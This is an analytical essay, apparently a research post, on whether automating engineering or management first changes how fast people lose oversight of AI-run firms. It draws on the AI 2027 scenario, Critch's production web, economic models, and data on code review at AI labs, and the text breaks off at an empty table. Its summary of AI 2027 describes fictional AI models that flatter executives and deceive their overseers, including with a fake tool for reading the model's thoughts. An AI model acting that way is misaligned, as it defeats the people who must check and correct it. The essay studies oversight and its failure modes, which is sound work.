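In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, people keep the power to choose for only a few months after engineering is automated (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which focuses on AI that can speed up its own research. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander is the blogger who wrote about the "ascended economy".

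The scenario measures the loop by how fast OpenBrain improves its algorithms compared with how fast it would without AI:

| Date in the story | Speed of algorithmic progress | What OpenBrain's researchers do |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 times | Manage a capable but scatterbrained assistant |
| January 2027 | 3 times | Each manage a team of AI systems |
| March 2027 | 4 times | Leave the coding to AI, but direct it and choose research |
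| June 2027 | 10 times | Mostly struggle to contribute, though the best still give useful guidance |
| September 2027 | About 50 times | Barely follow the work |

The number of automated workers grows much more than the speed of AI progress. In March, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times human speed, but bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding mean that progress is only four times as fast. Better algorithms also account for only about half of AI progress. The rest comes from computing power, which grows at its usual rate, so when algorithms improve ten times as fast, overall progress is about five times as fast.

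Review becomes difficult as soon as coding is automated. In *AI 2027*, people need several days to check what the model Agent-3 does in one day. OpenBrain makes the work manageable by having the previous model help them, but then a weaker model is supervising a stronger one.

Agent-3 then moves into management by earning executives' trust. In the summer of 2027, it begins advising on how to allocate resources and deal with the government. Executives are wary at first, but its short-term advice is consistently good. It is less useful on decisions whose effects are hard to judge, partly because it tends to tell people what they want to hear. The executives' experience with its short-term advice is therefore a poor guide to its advice on those decisions. Here too, the company hands over management gradually because a tool turns out to be useful for something else, although the tool is for engineering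 rather than negotiation.

By September 2027 in the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain's staff oversee its AI systems roughly the way its board oversees the company. They find evidence that the newest model, Agent-4, is working against them, but it is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. In one of the scenario's two endings, a committee of executives and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which then designs a successor whose code people can read but not understand. By mid-2028, the successor still needs permission for major decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations.

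That ending also leads to an economy that resembles the production web. AI plans new industrial zones and directs the construction workers through their phones and glasses, and by the end of 2028 the factories are producing a million robots a month. But people lose oversight there because Agent-4 and its successor deliberately deceive the people checking them, in one case with a fake tool for reading the model's thoughts, while Critch's version requires no deception. Better lie detection might save OpenBrain, but it would do little for an executive whose coding assistant honestly described a system too complicated for her to follow.

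### How the forecast has changed

When they published, Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, although their median estimates were later. For a while, the scenario looked too fast. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. The next month, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July, with more data, they raised this to about 75%.

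The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, then moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the forecasts slightly further. The group's other long scenario, *AI 2040* (2026) by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, is a recommendation. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040.

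METR's assessment prompted a much larger change. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to estimate that AI was making overall progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast, which put the acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this below 4%. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The term means AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecast relies heavily on one assessment of one company, and the simpler methods they tried gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

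Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, including managers' jobs, will arrive before 2028. If they are right, the period when AI can replace engineers but not executives might last only months. Executives would have little time to learn how to supervise systems they cannot inspect before their own jobs could be automated.

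## Whether the order of automation changes the outcome

If AI can replace a company's executives within months of replacing its engineers, it may hardly matter which group goes first. Critch's claim is broader, because he expects the same outcome from either order without limiting the time between the two steps.

### What Critch claims

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch writes that under competitive pressure, it doesn't matter whether management or engineering is automated first, "as long as they both eventually get automated". He means that the market rewards speed in both kinds of work, so whichever kind people still do becomes the bottleneck and companies automate it next.

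Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who created the Alignment Newsletter, summarized the story with placeholders instead of job titles. AI automates $JOBTYPE, the companies that adopt it pull ahead and trade with one another, and a few of them later develop software that automates $OTHERJOB. The summary makes sense whether management or engineering comes first, which Shah considers the defining feature of a robust agent-agnostic process. But the swap works partly because the short summary leaves out who can still inspect the software halfway through and who can still refuse to use it, and those details differ between the routes.

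Critch applies the same reasoning to banks and governments in version 1c, the third of the slow stories, in which some banks automate and keep the companies' business instead of losing it to digital currencies. Machines end up managing the money either way. Regulators demand to know how the companies' objectives will benefit society, but competition between countries weakens the rules. Some people eventually ask for a shutdown, but to impose one, governments would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them to survive.

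Version 1c starts with a management assistant, so it is not another test of whether the order of automation matters. But Critch makes a similar claim in it about governments and banks, writing that it doesn't matter how or when they fall behind, only that they eventually do. Yet timing matters a great deal within the story. The shutdown fails because people ask for it after they have come to depend on the companies, and an ordinary law might have been enough a few years earlier.

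The order could be irrelevant in three senses. Both routes could end in the same place, take equally long, or give people equally good chances to intervene. Critch argues only that they end in the same place. He says the two versions differ in when things happen and who does them, and he asks readers not to concentrate on how fast the technology develops. He believes people could change the outcome, but he doesn't compare how easily they could interrupt each route. One of his suggestions is to reduce competitive pressure to a "tolerable level", which he notes researchers would have to work out for each area of production. That level could well be different for management software and engineering software.

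One commenter thought "resilient" fit these processes better than "robust", and Critch had wondered the same. In everyday speech, something robust is hard to change, while something resilient changes and then recovers. In the commenter's terms, the outcome is robust because the process is resilient. The distinction is useful here because people can act during the time a process takes to recover.

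### What the claim requires

For both routes to end in the same place, three things have to be true:

- Competition lasts until companies have automated both kinds of work.
- AI becomes able to do both kinds.
- Nobody permanently stops the process between the two steps.

The order of automation could affect whether competition survives. On the engineering-first route, a software maker whose tools help to improve themselves could pull so far ahead that it dominates one industry after another, much like the "fully general" company that Critch described in 2022. With no serious rivals, it could keep slow human executives and still not lose business. This might be just as dangerous as a production web, but one company would be in control instead of many competitors. Management software would not improve itself this way at first, so the management-first route seems more likely to leave many companies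 of similar strength.

If AI took over only engineering, people would keep authority over systems they could not inspect, while if it took over only management, they could still inspect the systems but would not direct them. In Critch's stories, AI eventually takes over both kinds of work, so the difference between the stories disappears by the end.

Timing matters most if somebody might stop the process. Critch's walkers reach the restaurant whoever leads them, but if the kitchen closes at ten, they may go hungry behind a slow leader. The same point can be put in numbers. Suppose that in each year between the two steps there is a chance p that governments, courts or the companies themselves stop the process for good, and that nobody can stop it after the second step. The chance that it survives a gap of T years is then

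(1 − p)^T.

If p is 10%, the process has an 81% chance of surviving a two-year gap and a 35% chance of surviving a ten-year gap. The chances to intervene also matter. With a five-year gap on both routes, the process survives 59% of the time if p is 10% and 33% of the time if p is 20%. If p is zero, the process survives a gap of any length, and Critch's claim holds exactly.

These values of p are only illustrations, since nobody knows the real one. It would probably change over time, perhaps rising as the danger became obvious, then falling as people came to depend on the companies. A temporary pause wouldn't count, because competition would undo its effects once it ended.

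Another commenter on the essay similarly concluded, without the arithmetic, that a disaster involving many competing actors is less likely if AI develops slowly, though speed matters less than in stories where a single AI system seizes power. The commenter reasoned that in the slow stories, people have to keep missing opportunities to coordinate and shut the systems down, and found no exact precedent for that, although the response to Covid and the approach to the Second World War came close. If the commenter is right, a route that takes longer is also somewhat less likely to end in disaster.

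### Whether competition is strong enough

One admirer of the essay, who has everyone they mentor on AI alignment study it, doubted its view of markets. Critch assumes that a large part of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change. The reader pointed out that big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may resist. The reader thought more work on the stories could resolve most of these problems.

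The objection concerns markets in general, but automating management is likely to meet more resistance than automating engineering. Customers rarely know who wrote a company's billing software, but they notice when no human manager will hear a complaint. Legislators can also require human directors more easily than human programmers. Engineering would then be quicker to automate. A company on the engineering-first route would automate its engineering early but might take years to automate its management, while one on the management-first route would meet most of the resistance at the start. The order would therefore affect the timing even if both routes eventually led to the same outcome.

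Christiano agreed with Critch that the differences between the stories hardly affect the risk, but his reason also counts against the stories themselves. He thought the most obvious ways for competition to cause harm were a race to claim resources in space and a war between blocs that save at different rates. He didn't see how the differences between Critch's stories would make either much more or less likely. Ordinary economic competition seemed to him far too slow to cause harm. He estimated that if the average owner saves 99% of their income and one careful owner saves only 95%, the careful owner's share of the world falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the loss is closer to a third, which strengthens his point.

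Even if Christiano is right that competition does little damage on either route, the order of automation could still matter. In his view, the outcome depends on whether AI systems do what their owners want, and the order could affect that. Automated engineers would speed up the development of more powerful AI, which would leave researchers less time to learn how to align it, but they would also speed up alignment research. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

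Critch replied that small advantages add up. He imagined two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture comes to favor efficient business over those values. The change is too subtle to prompt the leaders of A and B to meet and regulate it. The subculture makes A more productive, for example by building fully automated companies, and A begins to threaten B. By then A's leaders have little power to suppress the subculture, so B lets a similar one grow. Christiano still wanted to know why the subculture would get ahead in the first place, and the two didn't settle the matter.

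Critch's example depends on nobody noticing in time. That may be easier to imagine if engineering is automated first, because a board is less likely to debate a new coding tool than software that directs the company's staff.

### Whether governments would step in

The researcher Carl Shulman gave the most direct reason to think somebody would stop the process, which is that a few governments hold most of the relevant power. He put the annual output of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at more than $40 trillion and China's at more than $14 trillion, and thought AI and computing were even more concentrated. These governments regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If their AI advisers did not lie about a coming catastrophe, they would warn the governments,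 which could then force a slowdown. There are few enough of these governments to negotiate one, and they are rich enough to absorb the cost.

Shulman allowed that small companies or countries might use AI to match the great powers before anyone could block them, and that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks, although he thought they probably wouldn't. Critch was less confident, and put the chance at 10% or more that two or more cultures would lose control of AI this century by competing with each other, until humanity died out. His 2024 estimate was much higher.

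If Shulman is right, the order of automation matters more than Critch's claim suggests, because governments need good advisers before it is too late to act on their advice. Advising a government on a treaty or the future of an economy is closer to management than to engineering. The management-first route would produce software with that kind of judgment early, while human engineers could still check and change it. If engineering were automated first, governments might have excellent programming tools but poor advisers during the years when they could most easily intervene.

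Leaders might also trust the wrong advisers. Another participant in the discussion warned that leaders who see their AI systems excel in many fields may wrongly assume the systems excel at strategy too, especially if competition leaves little time to check. The warning was about military decisions, but a government could make the same mistake with an adviser whose reputation came from engineering. Shulman, however, expected systems powerful enough to run a war to be reasonably good at forecasting how it would go.

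Even honest warnings may not be enough to make governments act. A later post, *My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals*, points to climate change, where governments have had clear scientific warnings for years and still have not acted on the scale required. Drawing on the work of Kulveit and colleagues, it adds that AI could make action harder by shaping public opinion or creating economic dependence. The climate comparison suits a production web that harms people gradually, whereas nuclear war, Shulman's comparison, threatens everyone at once. The order of automation matters less if governments respond to the web as they have to climate change, because p is then small on both routes, but it could matter a good deal if they respond as they have to nuclear weapons.

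### An economic model of who supervises whom

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) presents a formal model of an economy in which people either do routine work or help routine workers with problems they can't solve. In the model, AI moves people up or down this hierarchy depending on which problems it can solve.

Each person has a level of knowledge z between zero and one, which is also the share of problems that person can solve alone. A "worker" takes on a job, and if it proves too hard, asks a "solver" for help. Each request takes up a fraction h of the solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer. Since a worker needs help with a share 1 − z of jobs, one solver can support

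n = 1/(h(1 − z))

workers. If h is one half, a solver can support only two workers who know nothing, but about 13 who can solve 85% of problems. The people who know most become solvers, because a solver's knowledge is useful on many jobs. In an example where h is one half and people's knowledge is spread evenly from zero to one, the dividing line before AI falls at about 0.76. Roughly three-quarters of people are workers and the rest are solvers.

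Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents that can fill either role and all know the same amount. They distinguish two cases:

| | Basic AI | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| What it knows | As much as a human worker did before AI (0.425 in their example) | As much as a human solver did before AI (0.85 in their example) |
| What becomes cheap | Routine work | Help with hard problems |
| Where people move | The most knowledgeable workers become solvers | The least knowledgeable solvers become workers |

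Basic AI resembles the middle of the engineering-first route, where software does the technical work and people decide how to handle the rest. Advanced AI resembles the middle of the management-first route, where people carry out tasks under software that has more knowledge than they do. The match is rough, because a solver helps others rather than giving them orders, and engineers solve many hard problems themselves.

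The model has exactly one equilibrium for each level of AI knowledge. An economy whose AI improves gradually from 0.425 to 0.85 therefore ends up in the same position as one whose AI starts at 0.85, even though its people first moved up the hierarchy and then down. This result is close to Critch's claim about order, but it follows from the assumption that people's knowledge never changes. In the model, a former solver who has done routine work for ten years can return to the old job knowing as much as before. Real people lose skills they don't use, so an economy's history can affect who can still supervise it.

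The model's final state also differs from a production web. As long as AI cannot solve every problem, some people remain above it to solve the rest. In a variant with enough computing power for AI agents to outnumber jobs, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed, but the most knowledgeable people still handle what it can't, whereas a production web needs AI that can do without them. Some firms also don't automate, even though competition in the model is perfect. An AI agent could earn money by working alone, so a firm that uses one has to match those earnings, which is too expensive for some firms. Companies may therefore keep people even if the doubts about inefficient markets are wrong.

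The same AI can shift people's roles in opposite directions in different countries. Becoming a solver takes more knowledge in countries where people know more or communicate more easily, so an AI system may count as basic in a rich country and advanced in a poorer one. Parts of both routes could then be under way at once, and companies that automated in different orders could trade with one another.

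People's reasons for resisting AI may also depend on how capable it is. In Ide and Talamàs's example, basic AI raises the incomes of only the most knowledgeable people. Advanced AI also benefits those who know least, because they get cheap help, while those in the middle lose income. If people who lose income are more likely to demand limits on AI, different groups would demand them at different stages. That could change the chance that somebody stops the process, although the model does not include politics.

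Several other assumptions limit what the model can show about the two routes. Firms have at most two layers, computing power is abundant relative to human time, and every firm uses the same AI. Everyone's knowledge also lies on a single scale, so AI can't be excellent at programming and poor at judging a business deal. Addressing Critch's question about order requires a model with at least two kinds of ability. *The Turing Valley* (2024) gives people and AI two kinds of knowledge each, so neither has to rank above the other. A firm can then gain by combining their knowledge to solve problems that neither could solve alone, which is impossible on a single scale. Such a model could in principle represent AI that learns engineering before management.

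The model leaves out oversight almost entirely. In it, firms can see exactly how much each person and AI agent knows, solvers have no aims of their own, and workers know when they have failed. An AI worker with a knowledge level of 0.85 asks for help with 15 jobs in every 100, while one at 0.425 asks for help with more than 57, so each job needs less human attention as AI improves. In practice, software can return a wrong answer that looks right. It then doesn't ask for help, and the mistake remains unless somebody checks work that appears finished.

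## How fast human review falls behind on each route

Review coverage is the number of items people can examine divided by the number produced. It gives a rough way to compare how quickly people lose track of the work on each route. Most of the numbers in the calculations below are illustrative, not forecasts.

### Coverage when output keeps doubling

Suppose a company's output doubles every T months while the number of items its staff can examine stays the same. Coverage then halves every T months, so it falls from r to q in

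T × log₂(r/q) months.

If output doubles every six months, a company that starts by reviewing everything will review only 10% after about 20 months. Doubling the number of reviewers delays this by only six months. Even if the company doubles its reviewers every two years, the share it reviews still halves every eight months and reaches 10% after about 27 months.

On the management-first route, a board might examine 40 of the 200 major decisions its company makes each year, or 20%. If management software raises the number of decisions to 2,000, those 40 are 2%. If the board also halves its check-ins to keep up with competitors, it examines 1%.

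If a team on the engineering-first route reviews all its code and then starts producing eight times as much, the same reviewers can cover 12.5% of it. The eightfold increase comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports it for code merged per engineer and warns that it overstates the productivity gain.

These examples show that a company can lose review coverage both by producing more and by reviewing less. Halving the check-ins reduces coverage as much as another doubling of output. Engineering-first companies can also reduce review by laying off the engineers who would have reviewed the code. If half of them leave, coverage falls from 12.5% to 6.25%. The starting points and growth rates are arbitrary, so the examples don't show that management loses more coverage than engineering.

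Coverage falls only if the company releases work that nobody has reviewed. If every item needs approval, work waits for review, and a team producing eight times what its reviewers can handle adds seven months of reviewing to the queue every month. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data from the software company Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), but review time rose by 91%. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) recommends limiting the work entering review to what reviewers can handle. That would keep coverage at 100%, but a company that did it alone would give up most of its new speed while its rivals kept theirs.

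Review capacity may not stay fixed either. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests written by coding agents had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, about the same as for code written by people. Review coverage therefore rose during a period when the simple model predicts a fall. Agarwal and colleagues warn that some of their other results reverse if the developer who started the agent doesn't count as an independent reviewer.

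AI's work can also take longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. If each review took 11.8% longer, the engineering team's coverage would be about 11.2% instead of 12.5%.

### How long the second step takes

On each route, the second step is to build the tool that automates the other half of the firm. Engineering-first companies can use AI to write the tool's code, while management-first companies have human engineers to write it but leave business decisions to software.

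Amdahl's law, a rule from parallel computing, gives an estimate of how much the first tool helps. The part of a job that nobody speeds up limits the gain for the whole. If a project would take M months and a share f of it goes s times faster, the new length is

M × (1 − f + f/s).

In an example from *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a stage that takes 20% of the time becomes 20 times faster, but the whole process becomes only 1.235 times faster. Even if the stage took no time, the whole process would be only 1.25 times faster.

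Suppose the second tool would take 36 months to build without help from the first. On the engineering-first route, coding goes eight times faster. On the management-first route, all the waiting for decisions disappears. The results depend on how the 36 months divide up:

| What the project consists of | Engineering-first route | Management-first route |
|---|---|---|
| 60% coding, 25% waiting for decisions, 15% other work | About 17 months | 27 months |
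| 25% coding, 60% waiting for decisions, 15% other work | About 28 months | About 14 months |

The ranking reverses because each route speeds up a different bottleneck. With these speeds, the engineering-first route is quicker whenever seven-eighths of the coding share exceeds the waiting share. Better coding software would make little further difference, since even instant coding would shorten the project in the first row only from 17 months to 14.

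Nobody has measured these shares for either tool. The management-first figures are best cases because software may approve a budget in seconds, but it can't make a regulator or a customer answer sooner. Real projects also run many tasks at once. *Between Spark and Silicon* notes that faster generation may save no time if the work was already finished before its scheduled review.

Amdahl's law also suggests why companies would be tempted to cut review. Suppose human review accounts for 10% of the original 36 months. Once faster coding has shortened the project to 17 months, the same review takes up 21% of it, so it looks like a much larger obstacle even though it is no slower. Anthropic gives human code review as an example of a bottleneck that appeared when other work sped up.

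Companies might use their new speed to take on more work instead of finishing sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) contrasts Amdahl's law with Gustafson's law, which concerns doing more work in the same time. A company that used its coding agents to start more projects might not get the manager-assistant any earlier, but its reviewers would fall behind faster.

To combine the two calculations, assume that a company reviews everything at the start of the second step and that output doubles every six months. With the first mix of work, the engineering-first company reviews about 14% of its code when the manager-assistant arrives. The management-first company reviews about 4% of its decisions when the engineer-assistant arrives, because its second step lasts ten months longer. The longer step also gives people more time to stop the process, although they would know less and less about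 it. With the earlier illustrative 10% chance per year of being stopped, the process gets through the second step 86% of the time on the engineering-first route and 79% on the management-first route.

### What coverage leaves out

Coverage counts a $10 million contract and an order for stationery as one item each. Suppose the board in the earlier example always examines the 40 largest decisions, worth $10 million each, and all the others are worth $250,000. Its coverage by value falls from 91% of the original 200 decisions to 45% of the 2,000, while its coverage by number falls from 20% to 2%. Halving the check-ins reduces coverage by value further, to 22%. The board can pick out the largest decisions only if somebody ranks them correctly, and on the management-first route the software would probably do the ranking. The stakes of each decision can also rise, as Chan and colleagues expect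 if AI progress speeds up.

Reviewing a small share of the work can be enough to estimate its average quality. With a random sample of 100 items, reviewers can estimate the error rate among 10,000 items almost as precisely as among 1,000. Sampling is much less useful for stopping a single disastrous item, which has a 98% chance of getting through if people examine a random 2% of items. It therefore suits code with many small faults better than the decisions of a board that might approve one ruinous acquisition.

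More reliable AI also needs less checking. In Liang's model, a task consists of many steps, and a person checks often enough that each stretch between checks has at least an 80% chance of containing no error. The person has to check every 22 steps if each step is 99% reliable, but only every 223 steps if each is 99.9% reliable. A tenfold drop in errors can therefore offset a tenfold rise in output, so the oversight gap need not widen even though coverage falls by 90%. But each tenfold drop in errors takes about as much engineering effort as the one before.

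However, coverage can be high even when reviews accomplish very little. Suppose the board has 80 hours a year for major decisions and needs two hours to understand each one. If a new rule makes it approve all 2,000, it has 2.4 minutes for each. Its recorded coverage would be 100%, but it may not understand any of the decisions. *The Responsibility Vacuum* describes a threshold beyond which reviewers stop judging the work and rely on signals such as passed tests. Adding automated tests can make this worse, because seeing that a test has passed takes much less time than reading the code.

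Some evidence suggests that reviewers become less careful over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code on GitHub. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the number of comments per review fell by 22%. The reviewers also took longer to respond, which may mean they had a backlog. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise. Yu and colleagues consider habit the most likely explanation, but they had no direct measure of code quality, so improvement in the agents' code could also explain the higher approval rate.

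Measured review coverage also depends heavily on whether reviews by AI count. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,596 pull requests written by agents. About 39% received some review, but a person took part in reviewing only 16%. These figures are much lower than the recent ones from Agarwal and colleagues, who counted only merged pull requests.

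The AI reviewers must themselves be trustworthy. Anthropic estimated that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. Those bugs had reached users, so catching a third would have helped, but the reviewer would still have missed the rest. People have to check some of such a tool's verdicts to find out how far they can rely on it, which uses up part of the time it was meant to save.

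### Verification as the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, built a model of an economy in which AI makes work cheap to produce and the ability to verify it becomes scarce. Companies automate a task when a machine can do it for less than the human wage. They can afford to have a person verify the result only if that costs less than a budget B, which reflects how much safety is worth to them. The cost of verification is

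w × t/S,

where w is the expert's wage, t is the time before the results show whether the work was good, and S is the expert's accumulated experience. Catalini and colleagues call tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone". Companies have a reason to automate these tasks anyway, especially if somebody else will bear most of the harm. Strict liability would raise B and move some tasks out of the zone.

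The model suggests that companies will find management harder to oversee than engineering, because the results of business decisions usually take longer to appear. At the same wage and experience, verifying a decision whose results take two years to appear costs 730 times as much as verifying work whose results appear in a day. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) similarly argues that only formal domains, such as mathematical proofs, running programs and the rules of games, have checkers that take few resources to run and stay reliable even when an AI system is trained to get past them. Much of engineering lies outside those domains, however. Catalini and colleagues give the example of code that passes every test but contains a hidden vulnerability.

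Whether the model's conclusions hold depends on four assumptions.

Slow feedback plausibly makes verification expensive, but Catalini and colleagues' formula probably exaggerates the effect. It counts the whole period in which the expert is responsible for the outcome, not just the hours spent reading. A director can read a two-year supply contract in an afternoon and find its worst terms. Counting the whole period makes sense for an insurer, who pays if the decision goes wrong, but less for a director, who usually doesn't.

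No expert can work more than 24 hours a day. A company can add review hours by moving people from writing code to reviewing it, as the GitHub figures suggest some projects did, but only until everyone is reviewing. The model also allows for better monitoring tools, which let each expert verify more.

**Expertise fades without practice.** In the simplest version of the model, experts gain experience by doing the work or practicing in simulations, and lose a fixed share of it each year. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This supports the idea that fewer people are getting practice, though it doesn't measure their skills. If the yearly loss were 10% and all practice stopped, expertise would fall by about 15% in the 20 months it took coverage to fall by 90% in the first example, and would take about seven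 years to halve. The volume of work would therefore cause most of the early decline in oversight, while lost skills would make oversight harder to restore later. This version of the model leaves out any skill gained from careful reviewing, which could slow the loss. Many of the developers whose writing Agarwal and colleagues analyzed believe that such reviewing does build skill.

The effect of lost expertise on cost also depends on wages. In the main formula, verification gets cheaper as experts gain experience, provided their wages stay the same. In an extension, wages rise faster than experience, so the most experienced experts become the most expensive verifiers. Catalini and colleagues use this to explain why companies might not hire them, but it also means that losing experience does not always raise the cost of verification.

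**AI reviewers share the blind spots of the AI they check.** Catalini and colleagues model this with a penalty that makes AI systems drift from human intentions much faster when other AI systems check them. They assume the penalty is large and do not estimate it. Shared blind spots could let many more faults through. Out of 1,000 faults, a reviewer that misses 3% at random lets 30 through. If neither system can recognize 200 of the faults, and the reviewer misses 3% of the other 800, it lets 224 through.

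But the size of the penalty may depend on what the reviewer can see. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) compares several AI checkers on the same set of agents' tasks. A checker that judged only the agent's answer never scored above 0.70 out of 1 on a combined measure of accuracy with any of the eight AI models it used. The best checker could look up evidence of what the agent had done. With the strongest model, it scored 0.94 for precision (the share of its positive verdicts that were right) and 0.97 for recall (the share of actual positives it found). Independent evidence may therefore make up for some shared blind spots. These tests came with a list of criteria for success, though, which a board doesn't have for a merger. On the management-first route, the software under review may also have written most of the records that a checker would look up.

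## What happens to human review where AI writes the code

On the engineering-first route, people keep approving software they no longer understand. AI companies are a natural place to look for early signs, because their engineers rely heavily on coding agents and the companies have begun to publish figures on how they check the agents' code.

### How much of the code AI writes

In May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. These figures come from *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published on June 4, 2026, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* the next day. They cover only code that reached production. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experiments are included.

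Code merged per engineer rose eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. If Claude wrote 80% of the later code, its share per engineer was more than six times what an engineer merged in 2024. This affects who understands the code even before review. An engineer who writes a change by hand knows roughly how it works, and the reviewer becomes the second person who does. When an agent writes the change, the engineer who submits it has to learn it by reading, as the reviewer does, and either may skim.

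Other companies report similar shares. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said in an interview that AI writes 80% of the company's code, and Google's Sundar Pichai said that AI writes 75% of new code at Google and that engineers approve it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) includes both figures. The three companies may count code differently, so ranking them by these shares is not very informative.

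Writing code is only part of research and development. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of the whole process AI performs. By August, Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects the AI's course and approves the output. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

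According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude graded how much of each was automated. The rise since February is probably too large to be a grading error, but the exact percentage is less reliable.

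Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise and approve a task, as the definition requires, without understanding the result. The 26% could therefore include both work that an engineer studied closely and work that an engineer approved with little scrutiny.

### From approving each step to watching for exceptions

A coding agent can ask permission before each action, such as editing a file or running a command, or its user can let it proceed alone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced routine approval with watching and stepping in, which may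 be a better use of their attention if they can tell when something is going wrong.

Not all users can review the code that AI writes for them. Anthropic later analyzed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 to see whether people with no formal coding experience could direct an agent through complex technical work. Someone who can do so may get a working program but cannot review its code.

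Staff at the AI companies describe a similar change. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, published a scale of AI adoption in July 2026 and placed Anthropic on the third step, where development is automated and people deal only with exceptions. At the fourth step, which Anthropic was "pushing toward", Claude starts most of the agents itself, and hundreds or thousands run at once. Neither step includes a check that anyone understands the code. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

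Automated monitors take over much of the watching. One at Anthropic inspects agents' actions before they happen. In August it blocked about one in every 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, IT之家 reported. Another monitor reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and the 50 or so with the highest priority go to people.

People therefore read about one flagged transcript in 2,000. At five minutes each, reading all of them would take more than 200 people working full time, so some triage is unavoidable, though people would need to spot-check it.

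OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counts about three agent workdays for every human one, measured by running time rather than output. It also suggests that people still intervene a good deal in longer tasks. In the six months before the report, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An intervention shows that somebody was paying attention, but not necessarily that they understood the code, since a person can send an agent back to work merely because a test failed.

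OpenAI's figures also suggest that researchers are asking colleagues for help less often. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with their experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal help channels fell as well. Researchers presumably get faster answers from an agent, but those conversations were also how people learned what other teams had built and where it tended to break. An Anthropic employee complained that each request to Claude is "a lost bid for human collaboration".

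### Reviews and comments in open-source projects

AI companies do not publish how carefully their engineers review code, but open-source projects leave a public record. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 code repositories from 224 organizations that do prominent AI work. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents came into use, with the period from October 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter's sample contained between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests.

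The review rate is the share of merged pull requests that at least one person other than the author formally reviewed within eight weeks. The comment rate is the number of comments human reviewers made on specific lines, per thousand lines changed. It covers only pull requests that a person reviewed, and counts at most 20 comments from each reviewer per pull request.

Bodkin and colleagues separated out 42 "fleet" accounts, which had each merged at least 300 pull requests in one of the quarters. They describe these as accounts that use automation to submit code in bulk, but they selected them by volume alone and did not check whether AI had written the code.

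| Source of the pull request | Review rate, early 2024 | Review rate, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
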